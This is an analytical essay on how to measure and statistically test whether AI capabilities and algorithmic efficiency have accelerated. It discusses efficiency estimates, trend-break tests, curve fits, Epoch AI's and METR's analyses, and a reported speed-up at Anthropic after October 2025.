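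The median level gave a 16-fold reduction a year. A weighted average gave 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60. The results vary much more for levels with short records:

| Length of the record at a score level | Number of levels | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| More than two years | 3 | 9- to 16-fold |
| 7 to 13 months | 6 | 16- to 30,000-fold |
| Under two months | 3 | 2- to 11-fold |

Some of this difference may be real, because the shorter records cover higher scores and later dates. Only two models define each of the shortest records, and Scher gave those levels no weight. But the 30,000-fold figure, from a record of about seven months, raises the headline weighted average from about 25-fold to 57-fold.

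That record begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute. Scher acknowledges that developers didn't improve algorithms tenfold that week. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives another example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

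Both cases compare companies as much as dates. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute needed for a given capability differed up to 61-fold between developers. If a short record starts with a wasteful model and ends with an efficient one, the difference between their developers looks like progress over time. Such differences matter less over many years, with many companies at each end, but they don't vanish. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 and 2025 efficiency studies, wrote the Epoch AI article and concedes that the earlier study assumed equally good software at every company. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

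A comparison within one company avoids this problem. Scher compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute, an efficiency gain of roughly 40-fold a year. But it also wrote much longer answers, so running it took more compute, which offset part of the saving in training.

Catch-up can also be faster than progress at the frontier because developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Such estimates usually leave out the larger model's own training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it doesn't necessarily help a company become the first to reach a new level.

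The estimates also cover different periods and kinds of training. The 2.7-fold estimate covers only pretraining up to 2023, while the 6-fold and 16-fold estimates include some gains from reasoning models and other post-training. Comparing the three figures therefore does not show that software progress accelerated from 3-fold to 16-fold or 60-fold a year.

Ho's best guess is a gain of about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Scher's is 20-fold for catch-up, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. All these figures support a gain of several times a year, but the evidence is far too weak to show whether the gain was larger in one recent half-year than in the one before.

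### A few inventions that pay off at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the ideas behind the algorithmic gains up to 2023 and found surprisingly few, even though a steady yearly factor of improvement suggests a steady supply of new ideas.

The researchers began with ablations, which are experiments that change or remove one component at a time. In a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, they replaced newer components with older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements individually saved less than half the compute. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch to transformers, reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped.

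Some advances were hard to test this way, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, improved efficiency by a factor of about 2, better data by about 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens by about 1.6. Combined with the advances they tested, the total gain was 76-fold, almost 300 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had extrapolated for about the same period.

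Gundlach and colleagues next looked for gains that grow with compute. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that process text one token at a time, at a range of sizes. To reach a fairly high error, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer. To reach a lower error, which takes more compute, it needed 29 times as much. The gap between a modern transformer and one without the improvements made after 2017 did not widen in this way.

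They also calculated the gain from changing how developers divide compute between model size and training data. An influential 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan had favoured larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. This correction benefits bigger training runs more.

Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the gains were:

| Change | Efficiency gain |
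|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| All together | 3,360-fold |

The total gain of 3,360-fold over 11 years averages 2.1-fold a year, but the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of it on a log scale.

A measured yearly efficiency gain therefore depends on the reference model. Suppose a company trains the same kind of transformer every year, using 4.1 times as much compute as the year before. Because the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with scale, a researcher who takes LSTMs as the reference will measure exponential algorithmic progress of 63% a year, even though the company has invented nothing. Measured against the previous year's transformer at equal compute, efficiency hasn't improved.

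The 352-fold figure depends on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, while the paper extends some results to 10²³. A small error in the measured slope becomes a large one over that range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* quotes a total of 6,930-fold from the same study, apparently from an earlier version, which is twice the latest total. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had credited the transformer with only a 7.2-fold gain, but their estimate treated its advantage as nearly the same at every scale.

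Better data may also explain more than Gundlach and colleagues allowed for. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and public training data from each year between 2019 and 2025. At their largest compute budget, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, while the newest design gave only a 3.7-fold gain. Together, the two improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year. But their runs were also small, and they suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which can learn from poorer text.

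Developers improve data continually, so attributing progress to better data makes it look less dependent on rare inventions. This explanation also fits the recent improvement in capabilities without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms don't explain well. Even so, yearly comparisons were uneven. The Pile, a widely used data collection, did much worse than the collection before it, partly because its scientific papers and legal texts helped little on the chosen tests. Someone comparing only those two collections would have concluded that data had become worse.

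*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises a different objection. Compute was growing and researchers expected to use it, which may be why they found algorithms that work best at large scale. If compute growth slowed, they might look for other kinds of improvement. The record up to 2023 can't settle this, because compute was growing throughout.

### None or one in a window

If two inventions produced most of the efficiency gain over 11 years, a short window will usually contain neither. The next table assumes that such inventions arrive at random, averaging two every 11 years.

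| Window | No major invention | One | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 91% | 8% | under 1% |
| 2 years | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 5 years | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| 10 years | 16% | 30% | 54% |

Two events are too few to establish a rate. Counting reinforcement learning on reasoning as a third would somewhat reduce the share of six-month windows with no major invention, but about nine in ten would still have none.

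A window without a new invention can still show rapid progress, because companies keep gaining from old ones as they add compute. For example, the transformer would have seemed to improve efficiency steadily in a window from 2019 to 2022, although researchers had invented it before 2019. A short window can't show whether the next invention is coming or how long the benefits of the last one will continue.

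The rare window that contains a major change can mislead in the opposite direction, by overstating the usual pace of progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the transformer was equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. If the whole field had switched within six months, that half-year would have shown nearly two and a half years of progress, or almost five times the usual pace. They also tested whether the rate of progress changed at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020, and only 2017 stood out clearly. The other years made little difference, so they saw no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though their data were too sparse to rule out a smaller one.

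### From first paper to frontier model

The date of an invention is also a poor guide to when it will affect the frontier. In September 2014, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio published a translation system that used attention. For each word it wrote, the system calculated how relevant each word of the original sentence was, but it still processed text one word at a time.

In June 2017, Vaswani and colleagues at Google removed that step with the transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, so computers could process all the words of a training text in parallel. OpenAI trained its first GPT in 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019, then described GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 used more than 10,000 times as much training compute as the largest model in the 2017 paper. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about how the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute, that increase alone made the advantage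 about 27 times larger.

Reasoning models have a similar history. In May 2017, Ling and colleagues trained a model to write out the steps of algebra problems before answering. In January 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which showed that a large language model could do this without extra training if the prompt included a few worked examples. The method helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, so nobody could have shown its value with GPT-2. Two months later, another group trained a model on its own written reasoning, keeping only the attempts that led to correct answers. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024.

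| Stage | Attention | Written-out reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | September 2014 | May 2017 |
| Version that drew wide attention | June 2017 | January 2022 |
| Frontier model | May 2020 (GPT-3) | September 2024 (o1) |
| Time from early version | 5 years 8 months | 7 years 4 months |
| Time from later version | 2 years 11 months | 2 years 8 months |

These are two successes chosen with hindsight, so they don't show how long the delay typically is. The Chinchilla correction had no such delay, because the paper that introduced it also presented a large model trained that way. Copying can also be quick, as when DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model four months after the preview of o1.

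A six-month window mostly records the last stage of work that began years earlier. If companies doubled their research staff today, improvements to data or training settings might show up within months, but developing a new kind of network might take three years or more. A flat result after six months would therefore be weak evidence that the extra researchers had achieved nothing. A sudden rise wouldn't show that recent research had become more productive either, since the ideas behind it might be old.

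### Why short projects favour the wrong methods

Rich Sutton made a related argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers often improve a system by building in what people know about a problem, such as chess strategy or the structure of speech. This usually helps at first. But over a period somewhat longer than a typical research project, far more compute becomes available, and general methods that can use it overtake the specialised ones. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

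Suppose a specialised method scores 60 points today and gains 2 points each time compute doubles. A general method scores 50 but gains 5 points per doubling. The 10-point gap shrinks by 3 points per doubling, so the general method catches up after about 3.3 doublings. If compute doubles every two years, that takes about 6.7 years. If compute grows fivefold a year, as it has for the largest language models, that takes about 17 months.

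Even at the faster rate, a one-year project would end with the specialised method still 3 points ahead. The researchers would have measured both methods correctly, but they would be wrong to expect the specialised method to stay ahead. If they kept compute fixed, they would never see the lead shrink, however long the project ran.

Similarly, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues note that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales. Small experiments can also lead researchers to back ideas that later fail. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

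Researchers can sometimes compare both methods without waiting for more compute, by training each at several sizes, measuring how quickly it improves with scale and extrapolating to a larger budget. This replaces a long time window with a wide range of compute. It works only if the trend continues beyond the largest experiment, and whether it does is the main doubt about the 352-fold estimate for transformers.

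Sutton's argument also depends on compute continuing to grow. If growth slowed from fivefold a year to a doubling every two years, the specialised method in the example would stay ahead more than five years longer, which would make it the better choice for many practical purposes.

### The missing months at the end

Public charts place a model at its release date, but its developer did most of the work earlier. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's system card. OpenAI spent the following months testing and adjusting it, and released it in March 2023. A chart that ended in February 2023 would have omitted GPT-4, even though the model had existed for half a year.

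A constant delay doesn't change the measured pace. If every company releases its models six months after training, the whole line moves six months to the right and keeps its slope. The chart then gives the correct pace for an earlier period. A changing delay does affect the slope:

measured pace = true pace × (window − increase in delay) / window

If the delay before models are released grows by three months during a six-month window, the released models represent only three months of progress, so the measured pace is half the true one. Over three years, the same change lowers the measured pace by 8%. If companies shorten the delay by three months instead, a six-month window makes progress look 50% faster than it is.

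Testing adds a further delay between a model's release and its appearance in a benchmark series. Epidemiologists face a similar problem with recent infections. Suppose 100 people fall ill every day, and laboratories report 20% of cases on the same day, 50% within one day, 80% within two and all within three. The counts for the last four days will be 100, 80, 50 and 20. The epidemic seems to be collapsing, although the number of new cases each day hasn't changed.

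Epidemiologists correct for this by dividing each count by the share of cases they expect laboratories to have reported so far. If they expect that share to be 20%, a count of 20 becomes 100 again. The division also magnifies chance variation. A count of 20 typically varies by about 4.5, which becomes about 22 after the division, while a complete count of 100 varies by about 10.

The same correction would work less well for AI. Epidemiologists can learn the usual delays from thousands of past cases, while a capability index may gain only seven or eight record-setting models a year. The delays also vary with each company's plans and each tester's workload. A developer may also never release a model it has trained, in which case the model's results will stay missing however long we wait.

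How much a testing delay distorts the measured pace depends on the calculation. Suppose the frontier rises by 15 points a year, but testers haven't yet scored any model from the last two months. Comparing the best scores on the first and last day of a six-month window gives 10 points a year, because the window contains only four months of visible progress. Over a two-year window, the same delay gives 13.8 points a year. A line fitted only to record-setting models avoids this false slowdown, but it omits the newest models, which would have the most influence on its slope.

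The gap can take up most of a short window. METR added no model to its chart between May and October 2026, so a six-month window ending in October would have had no new models for about five months, however quickly AI was improving.

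## Which methods estimate a trend and detect a change in it?

A researcher can summarise the same scores with one straight line, two lines with a break between them, a curve, or a line whose slope drifts. Each choice assumes something about how the pace of progress can change. When there are only about 20 record-setting models in the data, different assumptions can give different answers.

### One straight line

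The simplest model is

y = a + b × t + e

where y is an index score or the logarithm of a task horizon, t is the release date, b is the pace and e is a random error. The usual fit, least squares, assumes that the pace never changes and that the errors are independent and about equally large.

In its September 2026 analysis of the ECI, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest. To show how uncertain the slopes are, it refitted each line to 500 resampled versions of the index. Its forecast of the next record also accounts for the scatter of models around the line. For reasoning models, the line reaches 170 on January 1, 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176.

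A single trend line misleads if the pace of progress has changed, and its slope may not show this. In the same data, 18 models of either type beat every earlier model, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A line through all 18 rises by 13.6 points a year, close to the 14.2 for the reasoning models alone. But GPT-4 is 9 points above the 18-model line, and the next four models are all about 4 points below it. The line's slope is close to the recent one only because a jump in scores between June and September 2024 offsets the slow progress before it.

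### Two lines with a break

To allow for one change of pace, researchers can join two lines at a breakpoint τ:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ) + e

The slope is b before τ and b + c afterwards, and the two segments meet at τ. Adding a term that is zero before τ and constant afterwards also allows a level shift, so the fit becomes two unconnected lines.

These are the three fits to the 18 records:

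| Fit | Parameters | Sum of squared errors | Latest pace (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 166.7 | 13.6 |
| Two joined lines | 4 | 30.9 | 15.8 |
| Two unconnected lines | 5 | 19.3 | 14.2 |

The unconnected lines fit best with a break between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and o1-mini in September, where the level jumps by about 8 points. The joined lines have to reach the level of the first reasoning models without a jump, so they start climbing by February 2024, more than six months before those models came out. Ho and colleagues looked for a single breakpoint in their own scores and found it in April 2024, possibly for the same reason.

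If researchers know the date of a possible break in advance, they can use a Chow test, which compares one line with two unconnected ones. *Early-Warning Signals of Political Risk in Stablecoin Markets* (2025), a finance paper, gives the formula:

F = ((SSR₀ − SSR₁) / q) / (SSR₁ / (n − 2q))

SSR₀ is the sum of squared errors for one line, SSR₁ is the sum for two, n is the number of observations, and q is the number of parameters that can change (here two, the level and the slope). For the break in the summer of 2024, F is 53. If the break date is fixed in advance and the errors are independent, noise alone would produce an F above 3.7 only 5% of the time.

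### Choosing the date after seeing the data

But researchers usually pick the date after looking at the chart. In the ECI data, F is 32 for a break after the third record, 36 after the fourth, 53 after the fifth and 15 after the sixth. Anyone who reports only the largest value has in effect run many tests. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the chance of at least one false alarm is lower, but still well above 5%.

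*Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018), a survey of these methods, traces the standard correction for searching over many dates to Quandt, who in 1960 proposed testing at the date where the evidence for a break is strongest. Researchers compare the test statistic at that date with the largest values that would arise if there were no break. Those values depend on the range of dates searched, because a wider search is more likely to find a large value by chance.

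A researcher can use a bootstrap to estimate how large the maximum test statistic for a break tends to be when the trend has no break. The researcher fits one line to the data, simulates thousands of series by adding random errors to it, and searches each series for its best break. The maximum from the real data counts as significant if it exceeds 95% of the simulated maxima. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) recommends always using a bootstrap, even where published tables give a threshold.

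These tests can't detect a change at the end of the series, where people most want to find a speed-up. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) describes how researchers exclude a share ε of the data at each end, because a few points can't establish a slope. With ε = 0.15 and 18 records, each side of a break must contain at least three, so the latest break the test could find would come right after the February 2026 record, four months before the series ends.

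Another way to discourage false breaks is to charge a penalty for each extra parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this:

BIC = n × ln(SSR / n) + k × ln n

Here k is the number of estimated parameters, including the break date, and a lower BIC is better. With 18 models, a joined breakpoint adds two parameters, so it has to cut the sum of squared errors by at least 27% to lower the BIC. The three fits in the table have BICs of 45.8, 21.3 and 15.7, so the unconnected lines fit best by this measure despite having the most parameters. The penalty may still be too small, since BIC treats the break date like any other parameter, although searching for a date creates more chances to fit noise than estimating a slope does.

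The 2024 break remains significant after a reasonable correction for the search, but its meaning is less certain. BIC and the basic F test both assume independent errors. If shocks persist, a series with a constant average pace can drift in ways that look like breaks. The two steps from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini and then to o1 took six months and accounted for 12.7 of the 36.3 points gained over the whole period. These gains could be a single stretch of good luck rather than the start of a faster trend.

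The pace outside that burst suggests otherwise. The frontier rose by 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 13 points a year after o1. But the first figure depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval from 121 to 130. If the true score was 121, the early pace was about 7 points a year.

Researchers must also choose which past pace to compare the current pace with. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues for using a fixed period as the baseline. If the pace rises by 20% every year and is always compared with the previous year's, the ratio stays at 1.2 and a test for a doubling never detects one. The same test would detect a doubling after four years if the baseline were fixed at the first year.

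### Curves

A breakpoint also assumes that the pace changes all at once. Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous. A curve allows for this by letting the slope rise throughout the window. These are the five curves that Epoch AI tried in its April 2026 study:

| Curve | Formula | Slope at time t |
|---|---|---|
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | b + c(1 + ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | b + 2ct |
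| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | bp(t + t₀)^(p−1) |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | bc × e^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | b / (t₀ − t)² |

For task horizons, y is the logarithm of the horizon, so every curve in the table describes faster-than-exponential growth in the horizon. Only the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, t₀.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warns against assuming that all faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity at a finite date. A quantity A grows faster than exponentially when its rate of increase rises more than in proportion to A. If dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity at a finite date, but if dA/dt = A × ln A, the logarithm of A grows exponentially and A stays finite at every date. According to the paper, A can reach infinity only if generation time, the time one round of self-improvement takes, shrinks towards zero, and faster-than-exponential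 growth that stays finite is much more likely.

A smooth curve gives the wrong pace when the change was sudden. Suppose an index rises by 6 points a year for two years and by 14 a year for the next two. A quadratic fitted to evenly spaced, noise-free data puts the current pace at 17.5 points a year and predicts 25 points a year two years later, although nothing in the data suggests a further speed-up. Two joined straight lines would recover the correct rates of 6 and 14.

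### A slope that drifts

A state-space model lets the pace move up or down at every step without following any particular curve. In its simplest form it has three equations:

yₜ = Lₜ + eₜ

Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + uₜ

L is the true level, b is the pace per step, e is measurement error, and u is the random drift in the pace. A Kalman filter, a standard procedure for such models, updates its estimates of L and b after each new score. Its corrections are larger when the variance the model assigns to u is higher, and smaller when the variance it assigns to e is higher.

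The effect on old data is easiest to see in a simplified version. Suppose that a researcher measures the pace separately in each half-year, and that every reading has the standard error of 5.4 points a year calculated earlier for four models. The update is then

new estimate = old estimate + K × (new reading − old estimate)

After many updates, K settles at (√(r² + 4r) − r) / 2, where r is the variance of the drift divided by the variance of the measurement error. The newest reading has weight K, the one before it K(1 − K), the next K(1 − K)², and so on. Older readings therefore lose weight gradually instead of dropping out at the edge of a window.

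| Typical drift in pace per half-year | Weight on newest half-year | Weight on data over two years old |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points a year | 9% | 69% |
| 2 points a year | 31% | 23% |
| 5 points a year | 59% | 3% |

The researcher therefore chooses an amount of drift instead of a window length. In principle, they can estimate the drift from the data, but about 20 scores contain little information about it. The model also responds slowly to a sudden change. With a drift of 2 points a year, the estimate reflects 31% of the change after six months, 52% after a year and 77% after two years.

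### Epoch AI's comparison of eight fits

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, compared many of these methods by how well they predicted later models. It used four measures:

| Measure | Contents | First forecasts start from |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Dozens of benchmarks, with GPT-3.5 added to extend the data back to March 2022 | June 2024 |
| Task horizon | The logarithm of METR's 50% horizon | January 2024 |
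| Mathematics index | MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, a mock version of the AIME contest, and MathArena | September 2024 |
| WeirdML V2 index | Machine-learning problems with five attempts to submit working code and no external tools | January 2025 |

Epoch AI built the last two indices by applying the S-curve formula behind the ECI to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. For WeirdML, it first corrected for points a model could earn by guessing and for questions on which a perfect score was impossible.

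Five of the eight fits were the curves above. The other three were a straight line, two joined lines if BIC justified a breakpoint, and a "reasoning split" of two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others.

Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. The first used only models that set a record on release, and the second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third turned the records into a daily series by repeating the best score until a model beat it. The fourth drew straight lines between records, so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

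Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the data up to an early date, tested its predictions on later models, then added one observation and repeated. It measured the errors for the next observation and for all observations within the next three, six, nine and 12 months, having chosen in advance to use six months as the main forecast horizon. Testing on later models makes it harder for a flexible curve to do well by fitting noise, because the noise in their data is different.

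For the ECI, the task horizon and the mathematics index, a single straight line from 2023 onwards predicted worse than fits that allowed for a speed-up. The reasoning split did best across the three, with a jump in level followed by a slope two to three times as steep. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

The best fit was often only slightly better than others. To test this, Epoch AI removed observations one at a time (or in blocks of 10% for the daily data) and compared the fits again. It grouped the overall best fit with any that beat it in at least 5% of these trials. For each measure, this group included several fits with rising slopes, so Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

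The split also used information that a forecaster in mid-2024 would have lacked, namely that reasoning models were coming and which future models would belong to that group. The cross-validation is therefore better evidence that the pace changed than that forecasters could have predicted it.

The split also doesn't show what caused the change. Developers began using more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months, and Epoch AI couldn't separate their effects.

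WeirdML has too little data from before reasoning models to rule out an acceleration, and the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may be smaller or absent in other fields. The study is strong evidence of a change in programming and mathematics, but weak evidence about AI in general.

### How soon would a speed-up show?

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their index would reveal a future acceleration. They simulated models whose true ability rose by 0.55 units a year until a chosen date and then faster, for example at twice that rate. In their basic set-up, 600 models appeared over ten years. They tested each model on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, which became harder at a constant rate, and kept only scores between 5% and 95%.

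They then ran their usual method on these scores and fitted two lines to the frontier, estimating the date of the single breakpoint from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set ratio.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models sped up. Raising the noise from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, a fourfold acceleration was only slightly quicker to detect than a twofold or eightfold one.

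In Ho and colleagues' simulations of steady progress, the method also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. These false alarms are connected to the short delay, because a test that often detects accelerations when there are none will also detect many real ones early. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method never missed one, only 23% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it for flagging possible accelerations, which other evidence would have to confirm.

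The estimate of two to three months is probably also too optimistic for real data. The simulated noise of 0.05 units equals about 1.2 points on the ECI, which is realistic. But the simulation adds about 60 models a year, all close to the same trend (or to one of two, if only some accelerate), which gives about 15 useful models in three months. In reality, most releases are well behind the frontier, and reasoning models set only 13 records in 21 months in Epoch AI's data.

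On real scores, the method estimated a pace of 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards. This 1.95-fold acceleration is just short of the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues had set, so the detector would have missed the clearest change of pace in the record.

### Exponential, faster or levelling off?

Evidence that the pace rose in 2024 doesn't show which curve progress has followed since. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the task horizons of 15 leading models up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was June 6, 2025. They claimed only that the data couldn't rule out progress leveling off.

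Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27 square minutes, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models, because a 10% error on a three-hour horizon counts about 1,300 times as much as a 10% error on a five-minute one. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so the two errors count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable.

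Later models contradicted the S-curve. Its inflection point was in mid-2025, when the best models had horizons of about two hours. An S-curve reaches half its maximum at the inflection point, so the implied ceiling was around four hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released four days before the date on the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours, or about seven on METR's private tasks alone.

The paper's second model, which is harder to dismiss, multiplies a base ability by a boost from reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues estimated that growth in base ability began to slow in November 2024 and that growth in reasoning would begin to slow in June 2026. They also proved that a product of staggered S-curves can grow roughly exponentially for a long time and then level off once the last component has matured. On this view, the trend continues only if researchers keep finding new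 methods, and a good exponential fit to past data can't show whether they will.

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compares exponential and faster growth directly. It uses a Bayesian model, which combines prior assumptions with the data and gives a range of plausible results. Each task has its own difficulty, which depends partly on how long it takes a person, and each AI model's ability is the height of a trend curve on its release date plus a random departure from that curve. The trend can be a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or an S-curve with a ceiling. Data up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025 gave these average dates for a 50% task horizon, with 95% intervals in brackets:

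| Trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

With the S-curve, AI almost never reaches either level, yet all four curves fit the existing results about equally well. For another curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, the data barely changed the estimate of that date from the prior assumption. The power law's exponent did give some evidence against slower-than-exponential growth.

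The close match between the four fits is weaker evidence than it seems. The main comparison estimates how well each version predicts results left out of the fit. If these are results on single tasks, a model's performance on all its other tasks already determines its estimated ability, and the trend curve has little effect on the prediction. Leaving out whole models, as Epoch AI did with later releases, would be a harder test. The priors also matter a lot, but AI coding assistants chose them and the author didn't test alternatives.

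A commenter on the post objected that some of the curves would fit badly if the data went back to 2019. The author then added the older models, and the four fits were still about equally good. But all of them were poor around a visible kink before Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The author thought two lines with a break would probably look better but didn't try them.

Other analyses are no more decisive. *BRIDGE* also finds roughly exponential growth, with the horizon doubling about every six months. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for a different measure, which compares AI reliability with human reliability. It also argues that faster-than-exponential growth in METR's own measure is not yet well supported. METR hasn't explored Bayesian models thoroughly but thinks they are unlikely to move its results outside the current intervals.

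The disagreement matters because small differences in curvature are hard to see at first. Suppose the first doubling of the horizon takes D months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

D × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d) months

If D is four months and d is 0.92, six doublings take 19.7 months instead of 24 at a constant pace. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the latest horizons. But with d = 0.92 the horizon reaches infinity after 50 months, while at a constant pace it never does.

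The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a parameter like d in its model. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that changing d from 0.92 to 1 moves the forecast date of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. METR sees a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, since an AI that could do everything people can would have an infinite horizon. But it says it has little data on how strong the effect will be.

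More task horizons might not settle the matter either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that a horizon can go to infinity while other measures of intelligence stay finite. It suggests also looking at how quickly and how far the time needed for each round of improvement can fall.

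## Did progress speed up again after October 2025?

Two years of data now support the change of pace that Epoch AI found in 2024. In 2026, researchers began debating whether a second change had started at Anthropic around October 2025, but there is only about a year of models to test this with.

### One model in spring 2026

The argument began with Claude Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, a published document describing its abilities and risks, Anthropic compared the slope of its index, the AECI, before and after a breakpoint. It divided the later slope by the earlier one, so a ratio of 1 means the pace didn't change and a ratio of 2 means it doubled.

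When a single model is far above the old trend, this ratio depends heavily on the breakpoint. Anthropic's next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, contains enough numbers for a rough calculation. A line through the eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. If the pace changed T years before Mythos Preview and then stayed constant,

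slope ratio = 1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × T)

| Breakpoint | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 2 months before Mythos Preview | 3.6 |
| 4 months before | 2.3 |
| 6 months before | 1.9 |
| 12 months before | 1.4 |

The scores are the same in every row. The choice of model matters just as much. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon after Mythos Preview, scored only 1.0 point above the old line, which would give a ratio of about 1.1 for a break six months earlier. A line through record-setting models leaves it out because it scored lower than Mythos Preview.

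That spring, Todd concluded that it was too early to tell. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the existing trend of the ECI, which also covers other companies' models. Todd listed several things to watch over the next three months, including whether the next one or two big releases would also be above trend and whether METR would measure an 80% task horizon of about six hours for Mythos Preview. METR measured about four hours, according to Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. That is less than six hours, but still two doublings more than the one hour Todd gave for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier.

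### What METR found at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the newsletter thezvi, METR's staff had access to information including scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and about 15 interviews. They didn't test the unreleased models themselves.

METR published its assessment on November 5. The AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering other evidence, the evaluators judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a simpler version, that one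 year brought as much progress on benchmarks as the previous two.

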